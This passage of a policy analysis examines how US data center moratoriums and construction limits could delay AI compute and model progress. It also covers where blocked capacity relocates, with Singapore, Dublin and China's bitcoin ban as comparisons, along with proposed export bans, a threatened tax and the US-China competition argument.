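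Gordon Johnson, head of the investment adviser GLJ Research, expected more disruption. He thought the Texas result could stall 13 GW in that state alone, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. That would be only about five months of national construction at Rystad's average pace. All these estimates are for temporary pauses. None covers a national freeze on construction already under way, which would put the whole 121 GW at risk.

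### Other causes of delay

Data centers often open late even without government limits. Goldman's May study found that about 72% of those scheduled to open within a year had historically done so on time. Goldman expected that share to be about 60% for the following year and roughly 50% over two years. Shortages of supplies and labor were the most common causes of delay. Some projects counted as delayed were only backup options, because developers apply in several regions at once and then build at the best site.

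The research firm Sightline Climate predicted early in 2026 that power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition would delay 30% to 50% of the large data centers due worldwide that year, Latitude Media reported. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, but that Sightline had found only nine canceled projects.

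Many news outlets later repeated a stronger claim, that half of the *American* capacity due in 2026 would be delayed or canceled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject this claim and trace it to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets retold in stronger terms. They recommend checking the filings for each project instead.

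These other delays can hide the effect of a restriction. A developer waiting a year for electrical equipment loses no time to a six-month permit pause during that year. But if it won't order the equipment until it has the permit, the two delays add up. Grid connections can take longer than either. The rating agency Moody's found that some power projects face delays of up to seven years, according to TechRadar's *America is building data centers*. A moratorium could start and end while a site waits for one of those projects.

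Rystad Energy thinks slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses do, pushing nearly a third of what is expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Goldman thought high spending could cut construction to as little as a year, so a company that loses six months to a pause might recover much of that time by spending more.

### From fewer buildings to less compute

Delaying a data center reduces the number of chips in use only if no other site can use the chips meant for it. If chips are scarcer than buildings with power, the manufacturer will sell them to another site, possibly in another state or country, and the total amount of compute hardly changes. If buildings with power are scarcer, chips sit in storage or the manufacturer makes fewer of them.

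Analysts disagree about whether chips or buildings are scarcer. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if the Texas moratorium applied only to projects without permits, people should worry more about supply problems, such as getting enough chips, than about the moratorium. But the research group BloombergNEF found that more than enough chip production was under way to meet demand, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. If BloombergNEF is right, a limit on buildings has a much stronger effect on compute than it would if chips were scarcer.

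Even when total compute falls, the companies building the most advanced AI may not have less of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, freely available models, systems that choose ads and videos, and fields such as biology and robotics.

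Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power individual AI developers had at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. The individual figures are uncertain (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and so is the total, which assumes that new chips take three months to go into service. If they take six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the five developers' share was about half.

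Developers with growing revenue can outbid other users for this compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic gained this compute without anyone constructing a new building for it. Epoch thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason that AI chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026.

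Leading developers can easily offset a small reduction in supply by taking a larger share of compute. Suppose they use 40% of all compute, and a restriction leaves the total 4% smaller than it would have been, about the gap in Rystad's most restrictive case. They could keep all the compute they had planned on by raising their share to just under 42%, leaving less for smaller companies and researchers. This is a problem for people who want to slow the most powerful models, since the shortage would affect those models last. If the total were only half of what it would have been, though, the leaders would need 80% of it, which would be far harder to get.

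The share of the world's compute that leading developers could still take from others is also shrinking. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs while the total keeps tripling. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Today's permit restrictions would mostly reduce the number of data centers opening from 2028 onward, when the leaders may have much less left to take from others, so a restriction that barely affects them now could affect them substantially by 2030.

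Contracts with cloud customers also limit reallocation, as does the difficulty of training one large model on chips spread over many small sites. Construction limits also affect companies unequally. All of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states where a new governor backed a pause during the campaign, according to Cleanview. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could cope better because they have more varied locations and greater resources, according to Reuters.

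A developer can also move compute between its own activities. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for serving customers. If it had 10% less compute than planned, it could keep research and training at the planned level by cutting compute for customers by 20%. That would reduce revenue, which pays for future compute, so a company could do it more easily for a few months than for several years.

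### From less compute to later models

More training compute generally produces a better model, but the gains diminish. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more compute, and they imply that each further improvement of a given size requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount. A shortage is therefore best measured by how long the developer would need to get the missing compute.

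A developer that plans to quadruple its compute every year expects it to double every six months. If it has only half the compute it planned, it is six months behind, and if it has 10% less, it is less than one month behind. The delay stops growing if the developer then returns to its planned rate of growth.

A restriction that lowers the growth rate has a larger effect, because the delay keeps growing. If the developer's compute triples each year instead of quadrupling, it reaches the level planned for the first year about three months late, the level for the third year more than nine months late, and the level for the fifth year almost 16 months late. A rule that permanently slows construction could therefore delay AI more than a one-year moratorium that developers quickly make up for.

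In Rystad Energy's most restrictive case, capacity would be 170 GW instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4%. A developer whose compute still quadrupled every year would make up the shortfall in less than two weeks, or in a few weeks if the missing buildings would have held the newest and most powerful chips. If the leading developers had already absorbed most of the world's compute and could grow only as fast as new buildings opened, the delay would be closer to three months. These estimates hold only if developers bear a proportional share of the shortage and do not shift it onto other users.

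These figures account only for growth in compute, but developers also find better methods, which let them train an equally capable model with fewer chips. If, for illustration, better methods tripled what a developer gets from each chip every year while its compute also quadrupled, the combined effect would grow twelvefold a year. Losing half the compute would then delay the developer by a little over three months instead of six. Critics of compute limits can fairly say that researchers will keep finding better methods while construction is paused.

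But researchers need compute to find better methods. They test new ideas by training models, often many times, and some methods that help a small model fail on a large one. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for research and experiments rather than for the final training of its models, according to Epoch AI. A shortage would also slow the search for better methods. In the extreme case where better methods come only from more compute, the delay in the example returns to six months. If AI systems carried out research, the search would depend even more on compute, since running them takes compute too.

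Developers can respond to a shortage of compute by running fewer or smaller experiments and choosing them more carefully. Some of the experiments they drop would have produced little. Research therefore probably slows by a smaller percentage than compute falls, although nobody can directly observe what a company would have discovered with more chips.

Recent progress in AI suggests that it depends on much more than the number of chips. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text (here, the company's own code) after the first and broadest stage of training. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

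New data centers alone are unlikely to explain such a change, because Epoch AI expected the world's compute to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Better methods are a plausible cause, though OpenAI may also have given pretraining a larger share of its compute. If methods are now improving this quickly, a limit on construction delays a given level of capability by less than it would have a few years ago. But each month of delay now holds back more progress, so a short delay may be more useful to people who want time to prepare.

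AI would keep advancing even if all construction stopped, because developers could still train new models on their existing compute and, unless the law forbade it, upgrade their chips.

### Overhang

A pause may also create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up while a limit is in force and may allow a fast jump in capability when it ends. During a moratorium, chip designers keep improving their products, researchers keep developing methods, and data center developers prepare sites and line up money. When the government lifts the moratorium, developers can use all of this at once.

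Rystad Energy expects most of the capacity delayed by the pauses to be running by the end of 2030. A building that opens late may also hold better chips than its owner first planned. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing for the same money each year, so a building that opens a year late can have more compute than if it had opened on time and kept its original chips.

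Even so, a limit on construction probably creates less overhang than a limit on training. If a government banned large training runs but let companies keep building, they would have enormous data centers ready on the day the ban ended. After a construction moratorium, they would still need a year or two to build, and the delayed projects would compete for the same electricians and transformers. Companies also have little reason to stockpile chips, which lose value every year. The proposed national freeze is a partial exception, because it would leave many half-finished buildings that developers could complete quickly once it ended.

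Developers can adopt better methods much faster than they can build data centers. They can apply a technique discovered during a pause to each new chip as soon as the chip is running, and often to existing chips immediately. Limits on construction can't easily prevent this part of the overhang, although a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce it.

A pause gives officials more time to prepare, even if AI progress later jumps back to its original path. If a dangerous capability arrives in 2030 instead of 2029, they have had an extra year. But because of the jump, they may see fewer intermediate models and so have less chance to learn from smaller failures before facing larger ones. A government could reduce this risk by approving the waiting projects gradually instead of all at once.

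## Where blocked data centers go instead

A developer that fails to get a permit can wait, give up, or build somewhere else. If it builds somewhere else, the refusal reduces compute in one state or country but may leave the world's total almost unchanged. People who want AI to slow down worldwide therefore need to know how much of the blocked capacity moves, and those who worry about the American lead also need to know where it goes.

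### The displacement rate

The displacement rate, *d*, is the share of blocked capacity that developers build elsewhere instead. The effect on the world's total is then:

net global reduction = domestic cut × (1 − *d*)

In Rystad Energy's most restrictive case, pauses would lower American capacity at the end of 2029 by 7 GW, regardless of how much developers build abroad instead. If they build 30% of it abroad (*d* = 0.3), that adds 2.1 GW elsewhere, and the world has 4.9 GW less than it would have had. If they build 80% abroad (*d* = 0.8), that adds 5.6 GW, and the world has only 1.4 GW less.

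The rate *d* depends on whether it is measured for one state or the whole country. Suppose Texas blocks 10 GW, and developers build 6 GW of that in other states and 1 GW abroad. For Texas, *d* is 0.7, because 7 of the 10 GW are built elsewhere. The country loses only 4 GW, and 1 GW of that is built abroad, so the national *d* is 0.25. Both calculations give a global reduction of 3 GW, but applying the Texas rate to the national loss would wrongly give 1.2 GW.

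The value of *d* also depends on when it is measured. If a project moves abroad and opens two years late, *d* is 0 for those two years and 1 afterward, so a restriction can cause a real delay even if *d* is high in the long run. *d* can also exceed 1, because a developer may build more than it first planned if land and power are cheaper at the new site. The restriction then raises the world's total data center capacity.

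### Four destinations

The formula treats all moved capacity alike. For national power and for oversight, though, the destination matters a great deal.

| Where the capacity goes | World's compute | Home country's lead | Legal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another site in the same country | Recovers after a delay | Recovers too | National law still applies, but the state or town that refused has no say |
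| An allied country, domestic operator | Recovers after a delay | Mostly kept, as long as the ally cooperates | Shared by the host and the operator's home country |
| An allied country, foreign operator | Recovers after a delay | Depends on who rents the chips | Mainly the host's |
| A rival country | Recovers after a delay | Shrinks, because the rival gains what the home country loses | Lost |

Companies are likely to try other American sites first. Stanislav Kazanov, a technology consultant whom Sunnucks interviewed, expects computing for American users to move to friendlier states, federal land or campuses with their own power before any of it goes abroad. Such moves would defeat a state's attempt to slow AI, but the federal government would keep all its authority.

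The American lead would shrink most if blocked data centers moved to a rival. A gigawatt built in China instead of the United States narrows the gap in compute by two gigawatts, compared with one if it is never built. American companies are unlikely to move data centers to China directly, since chip controls stop them from shipping their best hardware there. China is more likely to gain the compute through third countries. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* notes that Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centers outside China. Malaysia attracts data center investors from both the United States and China. A data center that moves to a friendly country could therefore still serve Chinese companies.

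It matters who operates the data centers built abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the investment value. Among projects with AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%. Chinese companies operating outside China had about 1% of the investment value.

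A government can apply its laws to its own companies even when they work abroad. It could, for example, make them keep records of who uses their chips, or check what an AI developer says about its use of compute. About 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States. Richardson and colleagues add 48% of the remaining 46% and conclude that American law might reach roughly 76% of the total.

A claim to jurisdiction is weaker than control, because the host country also has a claim and may resist. The 76% figure also uses investment value as a stand-in for compute, and 36% of the value in the data had no known operator. Some of that is probably American, since American companies account for about three-quarters of the value whose operator is known. A bigger limitation for judging displacement is that the data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they show where companies chose to build when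 they could also build at home. Companies blocked from building at home might rent from any operator with space, which could lower the American share of operators abroad.

### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, while a neighboring area wanted them. In the five years before the pause, the government had approved 768 MW of data centers on industrial state land, up from 307 MW in the previous five years, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*. The government then stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped their development on existing state land.

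The Malaysian state of Johor, just across the border from Singapore, had almost no data center capacity in 2020. By 2024 it had 397 MW, about 80% of Malaysia's operating total, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research office AMRO. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW in operation and another 602 MW under construction (Foo, *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*, 2026).

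If Singapore had kept approving data centers at its earlier pace of about 154 MW a year, it would have added about 460 MW in three more years. Johor had built most of that amount by 2024 and more than twice as much by mid-2026. It would be careless to conclude from these figures that *d* is well above 1.

Much of Johor's growth would have happened without Singapore's pause. Malaysia has cheap electricity, plenty of water and generous tax allowances. Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status* cites JPMorgan estimates that building there costs about $7 million per megawatt, against $12 million in Singapore. The AI boom then raised demand everywhere. Singapore also kept approvals scarce after 2022, so the later growth is partly a response to those limits rather than to the pause. AMRO lists the pause as one of several causes. We can't estimate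 *d* from this case, but it is good evidence that a neighbor with land and power can absorb a cut of a few hundred megawatts within about five years.

The move was also slower than some accounts suggest. W.Media's *Johor* describes a rise from 10 MW at the start of 2021 to more than 1,500 MW in 2024. That total, from the research firm DC Byte (2024), includes sites under construction or in early planning, and only about a quarter of it was running that year.

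Dublin had no neighboring region to take the data centers it blocked, as Johor did for Singapore. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to connect a new data center only where this suited the electricity system's needs. The regulator rejected the word "moratorium", but the law firm William Fry considers that the criteria amounted to one. Data centers that already had connections kept using more of their allotted capacity, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the national statistics office. In December 2025 the regulator reopened connections on demanding terms. The largest projects must have enough generation on or near the site to match their whole connection, and must match 80% of their yearly demand with Irish renewable energy, according to DC Byte's *Ireland reopens the grid for data centres*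 (2026).

Forecasts in the property consultancy Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) show the effect of both cities' limits more clearly.

| Market | Live capacity in 2025 (MW) | Forecast for 2027 (MW) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,110 | 1,154 | 4% |
| Dublin | 1,266 | 1,421 | 12% |
| Johor | 872 | 1,740 | 100% |
| Madrid | 250 | 495 | 98% |
| Milan | 186 | 490 | 163% |
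| World | 59,962 | 93,052 | 55% |

Some of the capacity that Dublin turned away may have gone to Madrid or Milan, but nobody can trace it, because demand is rising in all these cities. The limits clearly held down growth in the places that adopted them.

### Bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's public record and earn new coins. In May and June 2021 Chinese authorities began closing the country's mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the network's computing power fell from about 44% in May to zero in July, and that the American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August.

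The network's total computing power fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July, then regained its earlier peak by about December, so *d* rose from close to 0 in the first weeks to close to 1 within half a year. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the price of bitcoin was high that autumn and the network might have grown well past its old peak without the ban. Some of the mining also never left China. By January 2022 Cambridge's data again showed about a fifth of all mining there, and miners had apparently been hiding their locations.

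This is close to the worst case for a one-country limit meant to reduce the total, but mining is unusually easy to move. Each machine works on its own, needs very little bandwidth and doesn't have to be near customers, so an owner can pack it into a shipping container and plug it in wherever there is spare power. AI training needs thousands of chips linked by very fast connections in a building designed to cool them. The chips are easy enough to move, but such a building and its power supply have to be ready at the other end.

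### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, some production of goods like steel and cement may move to countries with weaker rules, raising emissions there. The carbon leakage rate is the rise abroad divided by the cut at home, so it is the counterpart of *d*.

Most estimates of carbon leakage are low. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies and found that leakage rates typically ran from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. The average was 6% in studies where the country also charged for the carbon in its imports. Those studies rely on economic models. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) used actual trade data and found no evidence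 that Europe's emissions market had caused leakage, though the market cost most manufacturers little in the years studied.

*Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker 2005) gives a far higher estimate. It models energy-intensive industries in which, as in AI computing, a few firms compete and large plants have a cost advantage. Leakage in such industries could reach 130%, which means that the climate policy would raise the world's emissions.

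A moratorium would probably cause more leakage than the 14% average, because factory owners usually pay a carbon price and stay, whereas a developer facing a moratorium cannot pay to stay. But much of the leakage in the climate models happens without any factory moving, because the restricting country burns less fuel, the world price of fuel falls, and other countries burn more. If the United States installed fewer AI chips, chips would likewise become cheaper or easier to get, and buyers abroad would install more of them even if no American company left.

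### How easily AI data centers move

AI computing can relocate more easily than steelmaking. Developers deliver the product over a cable and can train a model in one country and serve it from another. Chips lose value every year, so a company that has chips but no building to put them in has a strong reason to accept a worse site that is ready sooner. The largest companies already have staff, suppliers and customers in many countries.

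Sunnucks quotes Thomas Anglero, head of a Norwegian AI company, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI need American sites to serve Americans because distance adds delay. Kazanov agrees about serving users but thinks training could move to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico. The delay is a real problem for voice conversations, but not for much of what AI now does. A signal takes a fraction of a second to cross an ocean, which hardly matters to someone whose AI agent will work on a task for an hour.

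Laws restrict where blocked data centers can move more than distance does. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, and shipping advanced chips out of the United States can require a license.

Together, the data centers operating in Johor in mid-2026 had less power capacity than one 1,383 MW campus under construction in Saline Township, Michigan. Developers across the Asia-Pacific region brought 1.4 GW into operation in the first half of 2026, according to Foo.

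The displacement rate, *d*, should fall as the cut gets bigger. Knight Frank expects capacity outside North America to grow by about 12 GW over 2026 and 2027, or 6 GW a year. For *d* to be 0.8 in the 7 GW case, developers would have to build an extra 5.6 GW abroad by the end of 2029. Over three years, that is just under 2 GW a year on top of the expected 6 GW, which is demanding but plausible. Based on Rystad's forecast, a national freeze would block about 30 GW a year. Moving 80% of that abroad would require an extra 24 GW a year, four times the growth already expected there. Developers could not build that much quickly because the turbines, transformers and grid connections do not exist.

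Data centers also face opposition in the places where blocked projects might go. Thailand suspended construction of 49 data centers on September 4, according to Tsui's *Developers are rethinking data center design* (2026). Johor turned down about 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024. Malaysia now fines operators that reserve far more power than they use, after data centers drew only 55% of their approved capacity in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. In Finland, work stopped at two Google sites because the environmental assessment was incomplete. Google had already cut down about 400,000 trees without authorization, according to Punto Informatico's *Tassa alle aziende USA che costruiscono data center all'estero*.

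### Why a small country's limit hardly changes the total

Singapore has a little under 2% of the world's live data center capacity. Its pause may have blocked about 460 MW, which equals about ten days of the worldwide growth that Knight Frank expects in 2026 and 2027. If developers built 80% of that capacity elsewhere, the lasting reduction was about two days' growth.

A small country is thus at a double disadvantage, because its cut is small and *d* is likely to be high when the rest of the world can easily absorb the cut. Its limit may still do what the government wanted. Singapore and Ireland wanted to protect their own grids and meet their own climate targets, and a limit still relieves the local grid even if the data centers are built abroad.

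The United States has more influence than a small country because North America has 54% of the world's live data center capacity and about 63% of the growth expected over those two years. A small country can have similar influence only if it supplies something that others cannot replace, as Taiwan does with advanced chips. That influence comes from its exports, not from limits on its own data centers.

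### Companies looking abroad in 2026

The day after the November elections, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data center program in Malaysia. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it was looking for sites worldwide to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States. Sunnucks presents both as signs that American opposition is pushing companies out.

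The timing is weak evidence that American restrictions pushed the $15 billion program abroad. A program that size takes a long time to plan, and Sunnucks names no blocked American project that it replaces. A company could have anticipated the opposition as local moratoriums spread, but American companies were expanding abroad before any state acted, and they had other reasons to do so.

- *Before New York's order of July 14.* Microsoft announced a large investment in Australian data centers in April and Amazon did so in June, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Vows Tremendous Tax on US Firms Building Data Centers Abroad*. The 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and Oracle will operate part of the site, was also well advanced. Knight Frank expected its first 200 MW to open during 2026.
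- *Between the state pauses and the elections.* In September Google said it would invest €13 billion in Finland over two years. It already ran a data center there, and the money also covers clean energy and local partnerships, according to International Business Times UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026).
- *After the elections.* Alphabet's Malaysian program is the main example. Arnold Platz, a Hungarian technology executive whom Sunnucks quotes, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus".

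The spending figures fit Platz's phrase. Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions* reports that technology companies are committing roughly $750 billion to construction in the United States this year, about fifty times the size of Alphabet's program. The share going abroad may rise once the new governors take office. Through November, though, the evidence showed companies keeping their options open, and the strongest restrictions had been in force for only a few months.

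### The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The bill to freeze American data center construction is also meant to keep data centers from moving abroad. On the day it became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires in the United States. The U.S. Senate text defines the hardware broadly, as semiconductors and anything that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and data storage. It also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers between users within a foreign country. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says this would stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

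The ban would make displacement much harder. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project that disclosed what it used. With both the freeze and the ban in force, it would be illegal to put a new American chip in a new data center at home or almost anywhere abroad. That would also keep cheaper chips from raising demand in other countries. For hardware subject to American law, *d* might fall close to 0.

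The chip export ban would apply to allies as well as rivals. To qualify for imports, a country would need government review of AI products before release, policies against job displacement, and a local right to reject data centers. It is hard to think of a country that has all three. The United States would not have them either when the ban began, so other governments would have to pass such laws first. The first country to do so could import chips that American companies were not allowed to install in new buildings at home, making it an obvious place for those companies to build.

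Advanced AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department applied it to foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, as it does with existing controls. The ban would not cover chips already abroad, which American companies could still rent. Countries that lost access would have a strong incentive to buy Chinese chips or develop their own. Those chips could replace only part of the supply at first, but they would replace more the longer the ban lasted. The text sets no end date for the ban, which would continue for every country without comparable laws even after Congress lifted the freeze at home.

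The ban has no legal force, because the bill never left committee.

### President Trump's threat of a tax

On November 20, Trump told reporters that the United States would not let its companies build data centers in other countries, and that any company that did would pay a "tremendous tax". He said China would otherwise "take all of them", and he singled out a project in Finland. He added that he had not yet told his own officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

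Trump gave no rate, starting date or legal basis for his proposed tax on U.S. companies that build data centers overseas. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Democrats will control Congress from January. A tariff would not apply, because a data center in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the emergency powers law Trump had used for tariffs does not authorize them, according to International Business Times UK. No bill or order on the tax appears to have followed by early December.

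If Congress did pass the tax, it would lower the displacement rate just as the export ban would, even though Trump wants more data centers in the United States and Sanders wants fewer everywhere. Building abroad would become more expensive for a company that a state had turned away. The company might try another state, and if enough states refused, some of the capacity would never be built. A tax meant to speed up American AI would then make the moratoriums more effective at slowing AI worldwide.

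Companies would also lose sites they need for other reasons. Bragg quotes her colleague Ina Fried, who says American companies build abroad for reliability and fast responses, and because some countries require data to be processed locally. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, argued that keeping everything in one country is itself a vulnerability.

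The most serious flaw is that the tax might not cover data centers that American companies only lease. Trump did not say whether it would. If it did not, a foreign company could put up the building and rent it to an American one. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters by debatearguments, describes the same loophole in a ban on building abroad. The compute would still leave the United States, but a foreign operator would run it. American law reaches such an operator less easily, and the operator could rent to someone else when the lease ran out.

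## The objection that restraint hands the lead to rivals

The competition objection has supporters in both American parties. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes a speech in which President Donald Trump declared that the United States started the AI race and "is going to win it". His administration's AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. His former adviser David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When New York paused data center permits, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the move "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, warned that "China wins", as Bennett (2026) reported in *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*.

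In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, and Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, call outright bans an "existential threat" to American competitiveness and security. They write that a ban in the United States does not stop anyone from building AI. The economist Daniel Lacalle makes a more detailed case in an article that Freedom Bunker (2026) republished.

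In its strongest form the objection doesn't require China to overtake the United States. Lacalle argues that deterrence rests on a margin of superiority, so a narrower lead is already a loss. And if AI advances anyway, the country that held back has paid for safety without getting it. The argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings great economic or military power.
2. Limits on American data centers shrink the American lead by a meaningful amount.
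3. China can take advantage of the opening.
4. The world would be worse off, or less safe, with China ahead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a more exact version of this objection, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that if they slow by more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This argument limits restraint but does not rule it out. In practice the limit is vague. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

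The second and third premises are the easiest to test, because they depend largely on who has compute and who can get more.

### The American and Chinese shares of compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates are based on customs records and chip production data. Older chips add little compute, so these shares are a fair guide to what each country has now.

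The American share of new compute rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 through 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's figures. China received about 18% of the chips, but they were weaker and supplied less than 10% of the computing power.

The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch thinks smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. China's 10% also excludes the chips Chinese companies rent in other countries, which make up about a fifth of the compute available to them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Adding rented chips would raise the Chinese share to 12% or 13%, although American companies have data centers abroad too.

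Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. By August 2026 it had 170 MW of power for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

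Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation, about as long as an American developer would have taken. That also casts doubt on the common belief that China builds data centers faster. Lacalle, for example, says China can complete a 100 MW facility in less than twelve months, compared with about 24 in the United States.

### Chips in China, power and permission in the United States

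China is short of advanced chips. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, and American rules also restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and it could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's individual chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

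A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, holds China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and Lacalle reports that in 2025 it added 430 GW of wind and solar power and 78 GW of coal. But Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that no amount of electricity can replace missing chips and memory. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* also cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data center with the same power as an American one would deliver only 40% of the compute.

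The commentator Shayne Heffernan estimates in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. So extra power plants would add little to China's AI compute for the next few years, although Heffernan believes that energy will decide the contest.

The United States can get the chips but struggles to power and house them. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be about 49 GW short of the power they need by 2028. According to Lacalle, new power plants and storage projects totaling roughly 2,600 GW are waiting for grid connections, and the median project takes about five years from application to operation.

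Lacalle's best point is that Washington has created a chip shortage in China that Beijing "cannot fix with money", and a moratorium would add a second, self-imposed shortage in the United States. He is right that a moratorium would tighten the constraint that already holds America back, but it would not loosen China's. Whether China can exploit an American pause depends mostly on a separate decision about who may buy or rent American chips.

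### Stock and rate of addition

Lacalle cites the same Epoch figures showing a large American lead, but argues that in a technology race "the stock of capacity matters less than the rate of addition". If one country has 72 units of capacity and adds 5 a year while another has 10 and adds 20, the second catches up in a little over four years.

This objection is stronger for AI than for most industries because the stock of computing power grows so quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of the computing power ever sold. A country that stopped adding chips would soon have a small share of the world's computing power, however much it started with.

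The United States, though, has an even larger lead in new compute than in existing stock. It received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, so even if China had received all the rest, the United States would have added 3.5 times as much. Lacalle's main evidence that China is gaining is a report from China's industry ministry that the country's AI computing capacity grew 146% in a year. That is a 2.46-fold increase, almost exactly the growth in worldwide chip sales, so at that rate China would keep pace without closing the gap.

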